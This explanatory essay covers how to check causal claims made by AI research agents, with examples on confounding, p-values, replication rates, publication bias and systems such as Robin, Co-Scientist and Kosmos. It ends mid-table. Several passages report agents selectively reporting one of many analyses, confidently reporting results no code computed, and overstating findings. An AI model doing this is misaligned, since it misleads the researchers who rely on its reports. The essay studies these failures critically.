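# Checking causal claims made by automated research agents

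## Research agents and what a causal claim needs

A research agent is an AI system that plans an analysis, writes and runs the code, and reports a finding by itself. It is built around a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) defines an agent as such a model with a goal and the tools to pursue it, such as databases and the ability to run programs. Researchers in biology, economics and medicine now use agents to analyse large datasets, and many of the findings are causal claims, or statements that changing one thing would change another. For example, "People who take this supplement have less heart disease" describes a pattern in some data, whereas "This supplement prevents heart disease" is a causal claim, and people may start taking the supplement because of it.

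Most of the tools for checking such a claim come from statistics and epidemiology, where people have argued over the same faults in human work for decades. To use them on an agent's claims, it helps to know what happens during a run.

### One run, from dataset to written claim

A run starts with a dataset and either a question or an open brief. *HLER* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a typical sequence for economics. Its system passes the work along a chain of agents that all use one language model, while a human researcher picks the question and decides whether to publish. One run used data from the China Health and Nutrition Survey, with 285 variables and 57,203 observations. One agent listed the variables, and another computed distributions, missing values and correlations. The system then proposed eight research questions, and the researcher chose the one about whether more education reduces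 the occupational gender gap among rural women. The system wrote the analysis code, produced results, drafted a paper and reviewed the draft, requesting further analyses over three rounds of revision.

Nearly every step involves a choice that can affect the result, including the early look at the data, which is easy to overlook. With that look, 87% of the questions the system proposed were feasible, against 41% when the model saw only the dataset's name and a broad description of the field. But an agent that has already seen which variables are correlated can propose a hypothesis that fits the data, and the same data then give only a weak test of it. The choice of sample matters too. Restrictions in the Chinese run left 19,466 observations, about a third of the original number. Every exclusion may have a good reason, but other well-justified exclusions might have given a different answer.

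The agent then has to decide what to measure, what to adjust for and which model to fit. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (Bertran, Fogliato and Wu, 2026) gave AI analysts the same data, the same hypothesis and even the same estimand, which is the exact quantity a study sets out to estimate (which effect, of what, on what, in whom). The analysts still had to choose how to clean the data, handle missing values and pick variables. On a question about television news and political views, their estimates ranged from negative to positive, even among runs that an AI auditor judged valid. A small choice can be decisive. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), 150 agents studied the same stock-trading records, and the choice between absolute and signed values in one calculation moved the median estimate from +1.6% to −0.6% a year.

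An agent also sees results while it is still working, so how it interprets one result affects what it does next. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents opposing beliefs about whether immigration weakens support for the welfare state. Two of them got essentially the same negative estimate from a simple model, then responded in different ways, either of which would look reasonable in a published paper. The agent with the anti-immigration belief treated the estimate as evidence of harm, while the one with the pro-immigration belief attributed it to differences between countries and switched to a model that adjusted for them.

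The agent's last choice is which verb to use for the result. Code that compares two groups returns a number, and the agent decides in the write-up whether to go from "is associated with" to "prevents".

### An invented example

In this invented example, an agent searches a health survey of 5,600 adults, half of whom take a certain supplement. Of the 2,800 users, 168 (6%) have heart disease, compared with 224 (8%) of the 2,800 non-users. The agent divides the users' risk by the non-users' risk and reports a risk ratio of 0.75, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.62 to 0.91 and a p-value of about 0.0035. It concludes that the supplement prevents heart disease. According to its trace (the complete record of the run, with all instructions, code, outputs and intermediate steps), the agent ran 60 analyses, but it presents only one in its report.

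### Association and causation

The ratio of 0.75 compares two different groups of people. A causal claim needs a comparison of the same people under two conditions, and statisticians express this with potential outcomes. For each adult in the survey, let Y(1) be 1 if that person would have heart disease when taking the supplement and 0 if not, and let Y(0) be the same thing without the supplement. The supplement has an effect on a person if Y(1) and Y(0) differ. Nobody can observe both, since each person either takes the supplement or doesn't, so researchers usually settle for an average over a population:

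- causal risk ratio = risk if all 5,600 took it ÷ risk if none of the 5,600 took it
- what the agent computed = risk among the 2,800 who take it ÷ risk among the 2,800 who don't

A treatment can be associated with an outcome even when it has no average effect on that outcome. Hernán and Robins, in the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), imagine 20 people of whom ten would die if everyone got a heart transplant and ten would die if nobody did, so on average the transplant makes no difference. Yet 7 of the 13 people who received one died, compared with 3 of the 7 who didn't, as would be expected if sicker patients were more likely to get transplants.

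This is confounding, the distortion of an estimated effect by a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. It could produce exactly the supplement result. Suppose the supplement does nothing, regular exercise halves the risk of heart disease from 10% to 5%, and 80% of supplement users exercise, compared with 40% of non-users.

| Group | Adults | Cases | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
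| Users who exercise | 2,240 | 112 | 5% |
| Users who don't | 560 | 56 | 10% |
| Non-users who exercise | 1,120 | 56 | 5% |
| Non-users who don't | 1,680 | 168 | 10% |

The users' cases add up to 168 and the non-users' to 224, as the agent found. But 7% of these adults would have heart disease whether all of them took the supplement or none did, so the causal risk ratio is 1. If the survey recorded exercise, an analyst could compare users and non-users within each exercise group and find no difference. If it didn't, the analyst couldn't tell from the totals alone whether the supplement works.

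Randomization solves the problem by assigning the supplement by chance, so that both groups have about the same share of exercisers and of people with any other trait that nobody thought to measure. *On the Uses and Abuses of Regression Models* recommends teaching the average causal effect as the result of an ideal randomized trial, one with an infinite sample, perfect adherence and no missing data. It also helps to read an agent's claim this way, by asking what trial would have given its number.

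*The estimands framework*, a primer for medical trials, lists five things that define an estimand: the population, the treatments compared, the outcome, the summary measure, and the handling of events such as a patient stopping treatment. The agent's sentence gives a supplement and a disease but leaves out the dose, how long people took it, and whether someone who quit after a month counts as having taken it. These omissions make it hard to say which effect the agent is claiming.

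### Chance: p-values, intervals and power

Even without confounding, the gap between 6% and 8% could be due to chance. The null hypothesis is that there is no effect, which here means that the risk is the same with and without the supplement. The p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the one observed, if the null hypothesis were true. If the risks were equal, about 35 in 10,000 studies of this size would show a gap at least this large.

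The calculation assumes that the null hypothesis is true, so it can't give the probability of that hypothesis. Concluding that the null hypothesis has a 0.35% chance of being true is therefore a mistake. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found errors of this kind in every group, including researchers and statistics teachers.

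More importantly for agents, Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind the calculation at once, including the assumption that nobody used the results to decide which analysis to present. A small p-value may therefore mean that the null hypothesis is false, or that someone picked the analysis because its p-value was small. Because the trace contains 60 analyses, readers can't interpret the p-value of 0.0035 without knowing how the reported analysis was chosen.

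The confidence interval has the same weakness. It contains the effect sizes that fit the data reasonably well, meaning those that would give a p-value above 0.05 if tested. Here it runs from a 38% reduction in risk to a 9% reduction. The "95%" means that over many valid uses of the method, 95% of the intervals contain the true value. The interval does not protect against confounding. In the exercise story, a survey ten times as large would give a much narrower interval around 0.75, even though the true value is 1.

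Power is the probability, calculated before a study, that a test will reject the null hypothesis if an effect of a given size exists. If the supplement really cut the risk from 8% to 6%, a comparison of two groups of 2,800 would give a p-value below 0.05 about 83% of the time. If it cut the risk only to 7%, that probability would be about 30%. Low power makes real effects easier to miss, and it also inflates the estimates that reach significance. To reach 0.05 in this survey, the observed gap has to be at least about 1.4 percentage points, so any significant finding would overstate a true one-point reduction by more than a third. An agent that reports only significant results will therefore tend to exaggerate effects even when it gets their direction right.

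### What the checks look for

The checks look for three main failures:

- **Selective analysis:** the agent tried many specifications (a specification is one complete set of analytic choices, from sample to test) and reported one that gave a wanted or significant result, a practice known as p-hacking.
- **Confounding:** something else, such as exercise, produced the difference between the groups.
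- **Claims that no data could contradict:** the wording is so loose that its defenders could explain away any later result, for instance "the supplement helps people whose bodies respond to it".

A supervisor of human analysts would recognise all of these. The first difference with agents is the price. Each agent in the experiment by Miao and colleagues fitted 100 specifications and reported one, and an analysis took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68. When people did this work, their available hours roughly limited how many specifications they could try before reporting a result. Agents remove that limit, and the finished paper is a poor guide to what was done. Reviewers who saw about as much detail as a typical publication gives found no major error in most of the analyses, although the agents had reached opposing conclusions. An AI reviewer passed 137 of 160, and a majority of human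 experts passed 31 of a sample of 40. Outright mistakes also seem common. In a report quoted by Cowen (2026) in *AIs vs. humans in economics papers*, an AI verifier found a severe error in 842 of 1,000 agent-written economics papers.

The supervisor does, however, get the agent's trace, which can record every abandoned model, something a human analyst rarely writes down. Bertran and colleagues needed this record to catch pilot runs that had produced confident reports of results no code had computed. But traces can be long. An average run of Kosmos, a discovery system that Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Kosmos*, involves 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 scientific papers. At 15 minutes a paper, the allowance its developers use for an expert, reading the papers alone would take 375 hours. A trace also covers only its own run. If someone starts twenty runs and hands over only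 the log of the best one, that log need not show that the other nineteen took place.

The supervisor can also rerun the same model with no memory of the last run, which isn't possible with a person who has seen the answer. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) tested one task on one dataset and found that results differed even between runs with identical settings. It recommends many runs with models from at least two providers. A single report therefore looks like one draw from a range of possible reports, and more draws are easy to get. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence than it seems, though, because the runs can all omit the same things. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, human researchers proposed some analytic choices that none of the 150 agents made. Similarly, if a survey didn't ask about exercise, a hundred runs on its data will all leave that factor out.

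### Why software tests do not carry over

Programmers already supervise coding agents that produce more code than anyone can read. They rely heavily on automated tests, which run the program on an input with a known right answer and compare the result. Google DeepMind says one reason agents are so good at code is that it is easy to check this way. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with biomedicine, where each test of an idea is slow and costly and settles only part of the question.

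A causal claim has no known right answer to check against, because half of the potential outcomes are missing. The supplement code would return 0.75 whether the supplement worked or exercise explained everything, and in both cases it would run without an error and the division would be correct. *Causal AI Scientist* presents a system that takes a question in plain language, chooses a causal method, runs it and uses a feedback loop to correct itself. Automatic correction of this kind reduces runtime errors, but it doesn't solve this problem, because a method can run without errors on data that violate its assumptions.

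Statistical software usually doesn't state those assumptions either. *Causal clarity in statistical software* (Korf, Van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) reviewed popular functions for causal analysis in R, SPSS, Stata and SAS, and found that none of them stated the causal assumptions behind the estimate in their output. Some of those assumptions, such as the absence of unmeasured confounding, cannot be tested with the data at hand.

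The closest equivalent to a software test is a simulation. An analyst makes up data in which the supplement has a known effect, runs the agent's code and checks that it recovers that effect. This is worth doing because it catches mistakes such as a reversed variable or a wrong formula. But the analyst also decides what causes what in the made-up data, so if the analyst leaves out exercise, code that ignores exercise can still pass.

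## How often published findings fail when tested again

Researchers can test a finding without knowing the right answer by studying the same question with new data. This is called replication, as opposed to reproduction, which means getting the reported numbers again from the original data and code. Several large projects have tried to replicate many published findings, and their success rates are a reasonable starting point for deciding how much to believe an unchecked claim.

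### The replication projects

The Open Science Collaboration (2015), in *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science*, repeated 100 studies from three psychology journals. For each study, a team picked one key result, usually from the last experiment in the paper. The team used the original materials when available and asked the original authors to review the plan before collecting data. The replications had a 92% chance, on average, of detecting an effect of the size first reported. If the original estimates had been right, about 89 of the 97 positive findings should have been significant again, but only 35 were.

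That count treats a replication as a success if it gives a p-value below 0.05 and an effect in the original direction. This rule counts a p-value of 0.06 as a failure, so the Open Science Collaboration used other measures too. The original estimate fell inside the replication's 95% interval in 47% of cases, and the replicating teams judged that 39% of the effects had held up. Combining the original and new data gave a significant result for 68% of the effects. This rate is the highest partly because it includes the original result, which is fair only if nobody selected that result for being significant.

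In *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021) planned to repeat 193 laboratory experiments from high-impact cancer papers. They completed only 50, largely because the papers left out so much information. The data needed to calculate effect sizes was public for only four of the 193, according to Errington, Denis and colleagues (2021) in *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*. A replication counted as a success overall if it passed at least three of five tests. Of the positive effects reported as numbers, 40% met that standard, compared with 12 of the 15 null effects (cases where the original paper had found no effect).

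The newest large results come from SCORE, a programme on the credibility of social and behavioural research funded by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The Center for Open Science led the programme and counts 865 collaborators on it. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, which reports the replication part, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) tested 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018. About half of the papers replicated. For roughly one paper in ten, the replication found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

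| Project | Positive findings tested | Significant in the same direction | Range across success measures | Effect size, original and replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Science Collaboration | 97 in psychology | 36% | 36% to 68% | mean correlation 0.40, then 0.20 |
| Errington and colleagues | 97 in cancer biology | 43% | 18% to 62% | median 85% smaller |
| Tyner and colleagues | 164 papers in social and behavioural science | 49% | 29% to 75% | median correlation 0.25, then 0.10 |

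Camerer and colleagues ran similar projects on laboratory experiments in economics (2016) and on social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* (2018). Tyner and colleagues looked back over these and other earlier projects and estimated that about half of replications usually succeed, with effects about half as large as first reported. The first psychology result may have been low, since Errington and colleagues cite a pooled success rate of 64% for 307 psychology replications.

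These rates cover only studies that someone was able and willing to repeat. A failed replication also doesn't prove the original claim false, because the new study may have missed a real effect by chance or differed from the original in a way that mattered. Still, chance alone can't explain failures on this scale. In the cancer project, about 87% of the positive effects should have been significant again if the original results were accurate, twice the observed share.

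Research agents mostly work with existing data, as the SCORE teams did when they tested the claims in 66 of the papers on existing datasets that the original authors hadn't used. The success rate was 51%, close to the 48% for newly collected data, but the median correlation shrank much less than it did with new data, from 0.13 to 0.10.

A successful replication doesn't show that a causal claim is right either. Tyner and colleagues point out that a study and its replication can share the same confounding. If exercise explains the supplement result, a second survey of similar adults should again give a risk ratio near 0.75.

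### The share of significant findings that are true

In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (2005), John Ioannidis set out a simple model of how a literature could contain so many false findings. A field tests a mixture of true and false hypotheses. R is the prior odds, meaning the number of true hypotheses for every false one, before anyone looks at the data. A true hypothesis gives a significant result with a probability equal to the power of the test. A false one does so with probability α, the significance threshold, which is usually 0.05. For each false hypothesis, the field therefore gets power × R true significant findings and α false ones:

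- share of significant findings that are true = (power × R) ÷ (power × R + α)

If the power is 0.8 and the prior odds are 1 to 10, a field that tests 1,100 hypotheses has 100 true ones and detects 80 of them. It also gets significant results for 5% of the 1,000 false hypotheses, or 50, so 80 of its 130 findings are true, or about 62%. With the same power and false positive rate, most findings are true if the prior odds are better than 1 to 16.

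Ioannidis then added bias, u, the proportion of otherwise non-significant results that researchers report as significant, for instance after trying other analyses. Bias raises the chance of a significant report from power to power + u × (1 − power) for a true hypothesis, and from α to α + u × (1 − α) for a false one. The increase is larger for false hypotheses because many more of them start out non-significant. With u at 0.2, the field reports 84 true findings and 240 false ones.

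| Prior odds and bias | True hypotheses | False hypotheses | True findings | False findings | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10, no bias | 100 | 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 62% |
| 1 to 100, no bias | 10 | 1,000 | 8 | 50 | 14% |
| 1 to 10, bias 0.2 | 100 | 1,000 | 84 | 240 | 26% |

When u is at its maximum of 1, every hypothesis comes out significant. Only 9% of the findings are true, the same as the share of hypotheses that were true at the start, so a reader learns nothing from a significant result.

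The arithmetic is sound, so the dispute is about the inputs. The prior odds matter most, and nobody can observe them. In *It must be very hard to publish null results*, Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock (2026) assume that average power is only 0.25 and that three quarters of the hypotheses political scientists test are true, an assumption they call generous. With those figures, 94% of significant findings would be true.

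Low success rates in the replication projects don't show whether the original findings were false or only exaggerated. On average, a test with a power of 0.25 roughly doubles the size of the effects that reach significance. Effects from such tests would therefore shrink by half on replication even if nearly all of the findings were true. They would also shrink by half, on average, if half of the findings were false and the rest were accurate. The cancer project offers some evidence that the findings that failed to replicate were false. If the failed replications had involved real but smaller effects, their p-values should have clustered towards the low end. Errington and colleagues found them spread widely, in a pattern they couldn't distinguish from chance. But a typical replication had a sample of about 12, so small real effects could easily have gone undetected.

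Another objection is that the formula treats a finding with a p-value of 0.049 the same as one with a p-value of 0.0001. Yet the Open Science Collaboration found that the strength of the original evidence predicted replication better than the experience and expertise of the teams. A stricter threshold can account for this in the formula. With a threshold of 0.005, the supplement survey's power to detect a fall in risk from 8% to 6% would drop from about 83% to 55%, but at prior odds of 1 to 10, the share of significant findings that are true would rise from 62% to 92%. The agent's p-value of 0.0035 would meet this threshold, but the 92% figure applies to a single analysis chosen in advance, and the agent ran 60.

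The value of u can also be disputed. The last row of the table depends heavily on a bias of 0.2, which Ioannidis assumed for the sake of the calculation. Someone who thinks researchers are more careful can use a smaller number and get a more optimistic result. In defence of his figure, some bias certainly exists, and the shortage of published null results suggests that it is large.

### Missing null results

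Publication bias is the tendency for significant results to get published more often than null ones. To measure it, Briggs and colleagues had a language model classify about 100,000 articles from 156 political science journals, after checking its classifications against those of trained graduate students. Among the articles that used statistics, 94% reported a significant result in the abstract, and fewer than 2% reported only null results.

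Briggs and colleagues then worked out how many null results to expect. With a power of 0.25, three quarters of hypotheses true and a threshold of 0.05, a test has an 80% chance of coming out null (1 − (0.75 × 0.25) − (0.25 × 0.05)). Most studies run several tests, so fewer studies are completely null, but with five independent tests about a third (0.8 to the fifth power) should still find nothing significant. To explain the shortfall in published null results, they estimate that such a study has only about a 4% chance of producing a published abstract that mentions any of its null results. Across the plausible assumptions they tried, significant results were ten to a hundred times more likely to enter the record.

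We can't tell from these figures where the null results went. Some may be reported in a paper but left out of its abstract. Others may have become significant after a change of analysis, or been rejected by a journal. Many are never submitted to one. A Stanford study reported in Time magazine found that researchers hadn't written up 65% of their studies with null results. In a survey by the publisher Springer Nature, *The state of null results*, 85% of researchers thought it important to share null results, but only 30% of those who had obtained them had submitted them to a journal.

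Briggs and colleagues cite a comparison in psychology in which 96% of ordinary articles reported significant results, compared with 44% of registered reports. For registered reports, journals review the plan and commit to publication before the results exist. In Briggs and colleagues' own data, 6.3% of articles with preregistration (a dated plan recorded before the analysis) had abstracts with only null results, compared with 1.7% of articles overall. Researchers who preregister may already be more willing to report null results, so preregistration may not explain the whole difference.

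Agents often search the literature to decide which hypotheses are plausible, and they may cite earlier papers as support for what they find. If most null results are missing from the literature, agreement with ten published papers is much weaker evidence than it looks.

### What cheap analysis does to the odds

When analysis is expensive, researchers have a reason to start with the hypotheses they find most plausible. An agent can test those and then go on to less plausible ones. Suppose it tests the 1,100 hypotheses from the earlier example and gets 80 true findings and 50 false ones. It then tests 10,100 more, with prior odds of 1 to 100, and gets another 80 true findings and 500 false ones. The longer search has doubled the number of true findings and multiplied the number of false ones by eleven. Only 23% of all the findings are now true, even though there was no bias and every calculation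 was correct.

An agent might limit false findings by using the literature to pick better hypotheses than people do, and it can apply a stricter significance threshold when it tests more of them. *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (Spick, Onoja and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem earlier in genetics, where a flood of findings appeared that other researchers often couldn't reproduce. The field responded with much stricter significance thresholds, pooled analyses and preregistration.

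The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) collects data from thousands of Americans through interviews, physical examinations and laboratory tests, and anyone can download the data straight into analysis software. The latest survey has more than 700 variables, or nearly 245,000 possible pairs. Even if no two variables were related, testing every pair at a threshold of 0.05 would produce about 12,000 statistically significant associations by chance.

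For *Explosion of formulaic research articles, including inappropriate study designs and false discoveries*, Suchak, Aliu and colleagues (2025) searched for papers that used NHANES to link a single predictor to a single health condition. They found an average of four a year from 2014 to 2021, then 33 in 2022, 82 in 2023 and 190 in roughly the first nine months of 2024. Depression was the most common condition, with 28 papers that each reported a different association as if it were the only one tested. When Suchak and colleagues corrected for multiple testing across all 28, 13 remained significant. This correction may be too lenient, because nobody knows how many other associations researchers tested and dropped.

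Some papers show signs of selective analysis. Of 14 papers on one index of inflammation, ten used only some of the survey years available. Two of these examined the same link with diabetes, one with data from 2003 to 2018 and the other with data from 2017 to 2020, although data were available from 1999 to 2020. Such choices may have innocent reasons, but the papers generally didn't give any.

In *Dramatic increases in redundant publications in the Generative AI era*, Maupin, Suchak and colleagues (2025) identified 411 papers that repeated the same NHANES analysis, with the yearly count rising from 12 in 2022 to 198 in 2024. In one of their examples, three papers reported that people with low vitamin D are more likely to be depressed, but a more careful analysis of NHANES found that the association disappeared after adjustment for diet quality and food security (whether people can reliably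 get enough to eat). The three papers had 30 citations between them and the more careful one had two, so a person or an agent that counted papers or citations would reach the wrong conclusion.

The growth extends well beyond one survey. Spick and colleagues examined 36 health and biomedical data sources and found nine where publications had risen far above trend and titles had become more formulaic. These nine accounted for 23,005 papers in 2025, about 11,600 more than expected from the earlier trend. The timing fits the spread of AI tools, but that evidence is circumstantial. Spick and colleagues counted papers without reviewing them, and they couldn't tell whether the papers came from paper mills (businesses that mass-produce manuscripts for sale) or from individuals working with a chatbot. Some of the growth may have had legitimate causes, such as new data releases.

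Ide and Nakayama (2026) report in *Epidemiological Alchemy in the AI Era Comes Under Close Scrutiny* that the publishers PLOS and Frontiers no longer consider papers that rely on NHANES alone, and that the journal *PLoS One* raised its rejection rate for such papers from 40% to 94%. Ide and Nakayama worry that rules like these will shut out useful exploratory work. The formula gives their concern some support. At prior odds of 1 to 100, with no bias, a significant result raises the chance that a hypothesis is true from 1% to 14%. That may well justify testing the hypothesis again on new data, but it is a poor reason to act on it, for example by taking a supplement.

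## What automated discovery systems have claimed and how the claims held up

The replication projects tested claims made by people. The record for research agents is much shorter. Zitnik and colleagues note that laboratories have confirmed findings from several AI systems, but they call the loop from hypothesis to experiment and back "still often anecdotal". Developers also choose which findings to publicise, so the cases below can't be used to estimate a success rate. Readers can still ask of each case who tested the claim, how they tested it, and which part they left untested.

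### Experiments on cells

FutureHouse, a research organisation in San Francisco, built a research agent called Robin and gave it a disease to work on, dry age-related macular degeneration, which is a leading cause of blindness in developed countries. In *Robin*, Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) report that the agent reviewed 151 papers and proposed ten disease mechanisms to study. Its first choice involved a layer of cells behind the retina that engulf debris, and it suggested looking for drugs that make these cells engulf more. It then read about 400 papers and listed 30 candidate drugs. Human researchers tested the top five and returned the data, and a compound that blocks an enzyme called ROCK stood out. In a second round of ten drugs, ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, performed best. It is already approved in Japan to treat glaucoma.

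The researchers decided which cells got the drug, so a confounder like the exercise habits in the supplement example couldn't easily explain the result. The size of the effect is much less certain. Robin's analysis found that ripasudil increased engulfing 7.5-fold compared with untreated cells, while a human analysis of the same measurements found a 1.75-fold increase. The human analyst also subtracted background signal, but Ghareeb and colleagues say there was very little, so the subtraction doesn't obviously explain a fourfold disagreement.

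The experiment used one cell line and one dose over about four hours, with fluorescent beads instead of the retinal debris that Robin had suggested, because beads were available. It supports the claim that ripasudil makes these cells engulf more beads. It didn't test the separate causal claim that the drug slows vision loss. In the abstract, the team calls ripasudil "a novel treatment" for the disease, but according to The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, they acknowledged that it needs further validation before it can be considered a viable treatment.

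Some of that work has since appeared. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025) updated *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* in May 2026, when *Nature* published the research, and it now includes a test in primary human retinal cells, which come more directly from human tissue than a long-established cell line does. Drug delivery is a practical obstacle because the disease affects the back of the eye. *Fibrotic Remodeling in Retinal Vascular Diseases* explains that doctors have used or evaluated ripasudil for conditions at the front, and that drugs of this type remain hard to deliver to the back in effective, lasting amounts.

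Google's Co-Scientist generates hypotheses, compares them in a tournament and revises them, while people run the experiments and analyse the data. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026) used it to look for existing drugs that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer. Oncologists chose five drugs from its 30 top-ranked candidates, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The team then asked it for candidates with no earlier laboratory evidence that they worked against the disease. Experts picked three of those, and one, KIRA6, inhibited leukaemia cells.

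KIRA6 was much less potent in some leukaemia cell lines than in others. In the most sensitive of the four lines, it reached half of its maximum effect at a concentration of 10 nanomolar, compared with 180 nanomolar in non-leukaemic control cells. Gottweis and colleagues point to this 18-fold gap as a possible safety margin. But two of the other leukaemia lines needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose high enough to affect those cancers would already affect the control cells.

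Another of the successful drugs, binimetinib, had already been tested in a mid-stage trial. Given alone, it showed limited efficacy in patients who had a particular mutation and whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. This may be a better use, but the cell experiments can't show whether it is, because they didn't compare the two groups of patients. In a later analysis, the system recommended binimetinib for frail patients who had already had many treatments, a group similar to the one in the trial.

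Three successes out of five are also hard to judge without knowing how often drugs chosen in some other way would succeed. A small comparison comes from research on liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue in the liver. Guan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested three drug targets suggested by Co-Scientist and two that one of the researchers had chosen from the literature, using organoids, tiny pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. Drugs against two of the AI's three targets reduced scarring without harming the cells, and neither of the researcher's choices did.

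With so few targets, this is weak evidence that the AI chooses better. If two of the five targets work and the AI had picked its three at random, it would have included both 30% of the time. The evidence for the drugs themselves is stronger, since the experiment included untreated organoids and many repetitions. One of the drugs, vorinostat, is already an approved cancer treatment. However, Guan and colleagues added each drug together with the chemical that triggers scarring. This tests whether the drug prevents scars, whereas most patients would need a drug that helps after scars have formed. They also note that many drugs for liver fibrosis looked promising before clinical trials and then failed in them.

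For Co-Scientist's third test, microbiologists gave it a little background and a question they had already answered in unpublished work. The question was how certain pieces of DNA, which can carry antibiotic-resistance genes, spread between species of bacteria. Within two days, the system's top-ranked hypothesis matched their finding that the DNA uses tails from a variety of viruses to get into new hosts. This is good evidence that Co-Scientist can propose a correct explanation when someone asks the right question. But the reason to believe the explanation is the microbiologists' own experiments. Without them, a reader couldn't have known whether this plausible hypothesis was right.

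### New analyses of existing data

Kosmos, the system whose average run involves 42,000 lines of code, mostly works with data that people have already collected. Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three of its reports and asked expert scientists to check them. The experts didn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They marked a statement as supported if their own analysis gave the same result or they found backing for it in the literature. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

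| Type of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The first row gives a reproduction rate, and experts can reproduce a confounded association just as easily as a causal one. Causal claims are more likely to be among the interpretive statements in the third row, which did much worse. There were only 19 of those statements, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. Mitchener and colleagues suspect that Kosmos confuses statistical significance with scientific value, and their evaluators noticed that it makes excessively strong claims. In *The hard parts of AI-assisted science* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, researchers similarly recall that Ai2's own system, AutoDiscovery, produced hypotheses that were statistically surprising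 but made little biological or clinical sense until experts applied what they knew.

A typical Kosmos report presents three or four discoveries, each containing about 25 claims. At 79.4% accuracy, about five claims per discovery would be wrong. If the conclusion depends on one of those five, it is poorly supported even if the other 20 are right.

The clearest causal claim among the paper's seven discoveries is that a protein called SOD2 reduces scarring of the heart muscle. Kosmos reached it through Mendelian randomization, a method that treats inherited genetic differences as if they were randomly assigned. If people whose genes give them more of the protein also have less scarring, the protein may be protective, provided that those genes don't affect the heart in some other way. A human team analysed the same data and got a similar estimate (−0.258, compared with −0.231 from Kosmos). Each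 analysis flagged 32 proteins, and 31 were the same.

The agreement is impressive, but the researchers had specified which software packages Kosmos should use, and both analyses used the same data and made the same assumption about the genes. Kosmos also proposed a mechanism in which a genetic variant disrupts a particular binding site. Mitchener and colleagues checked current databases and found no predicted site at that location. Laboratory tests of the mechanism were still under way when they published.

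Kosmos found that in ageing mice, a group of genes becomes less active in a part of the brain where Alzheimer's disease begins. It proposed that this decline leaves neurons displaying a signal that prompts immune cells to remove them. The team saw a smaller decline in the same genes in another group's mouse data, and a similar trend in human Alzheimer's cases. These results make it less likely that the pattern was a fluke, but they don't show that the decline causes the loss of neurons. A third process could drive both, and nobody in the study altered the genes to test this.

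An outside check of Kosmos shows that auditing an agent has its own pitfalls. In *When AI Does Science*, Nusrat and Nusrat (2025) examined three hypotheses Kosmos produced about radiation and cancer. They compared the genes Kosmos named with thousands of randomly chosen genes from the same data. This comparison is useful because many random sets of genes can predict outcomes fairly well in cancer data. They judged one hypothesis false, one uncertain and one well supported.

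The first and last of these verdicts are too strong. The "false" hypothesis concerned a correlation across only four cell lines. With four data points, even a perfect correlation gives a p-value of about 0.08, so these data could hardly have supported or refuted the hypothesis. The success concerned the gene CDO1, whose activity before radiation correlated strongly (0.70) with the response of 16 breast cancer cell lines. Only 39 of 10,000 random genes did as well. But Nusrat and Nusrat used the same dataset as Kosmos. If Kosmos found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for a strong correlation, the gene's correlation was bound to be stronger than nearly all the others in that dataset. A fair test would need cell lines that Kosmos had never analysed, and even then it would show only that CDO1 predicts the response. Showing that CDO1 influences the response would require changing the gene's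 activity.

### Economics papers and a model as judge

In economics, the largest public collection of agents' claims comes from the Autonomous Policy Evaluation project (APE) at the University of Zurich. Social Catalyst Lab's *Project APE* describes the pipeline. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude proposes a policy question, downloads public data, writes and runs the analysis, and drafts a paper. Eleven models from seven other providers help rank the ideas, audit the code and review the drafts. The drafts pass through six stages, including simulated referee reports. If the data are unavailable, the agent is supposed to move on to another question rather than invent data.

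Finished papers enter a tournament against articles from two leading economics journals. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a Google model, compares two papers at a time and picks the better one. The system swaps their order to reduce any bias towards the paper that comes first. The judge comes from a different company than the model that writes the papers, so that it won't favour its own style. A rating method developed for video games turns the wins and losses into a ranking.

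*The Ideation Bottleneck* (Li, 2026) compared 912 APE papers with 41 of the journal articles. The human papers won about 83% of their match-ups. To find out why, Li had Gemini score every paper from 1 to 5 on six aspects of execution. Two models trained on past publication decisions rated a short summary of each paper's idea.

| Measure | AI papers | Human papers | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
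| Execution overall | 3.84 | 4.38 | 0.90 |
| Analysis of mechanisms | 3.32 | 4.20 | 1.43 |
| Data quality | 4.03 | 4.85 | 1.05 |
| Choice of study design | 3.69 | 4.41 | 0.81 |
| Robustness checks | 3.91 | 3.98 | 0.08 |

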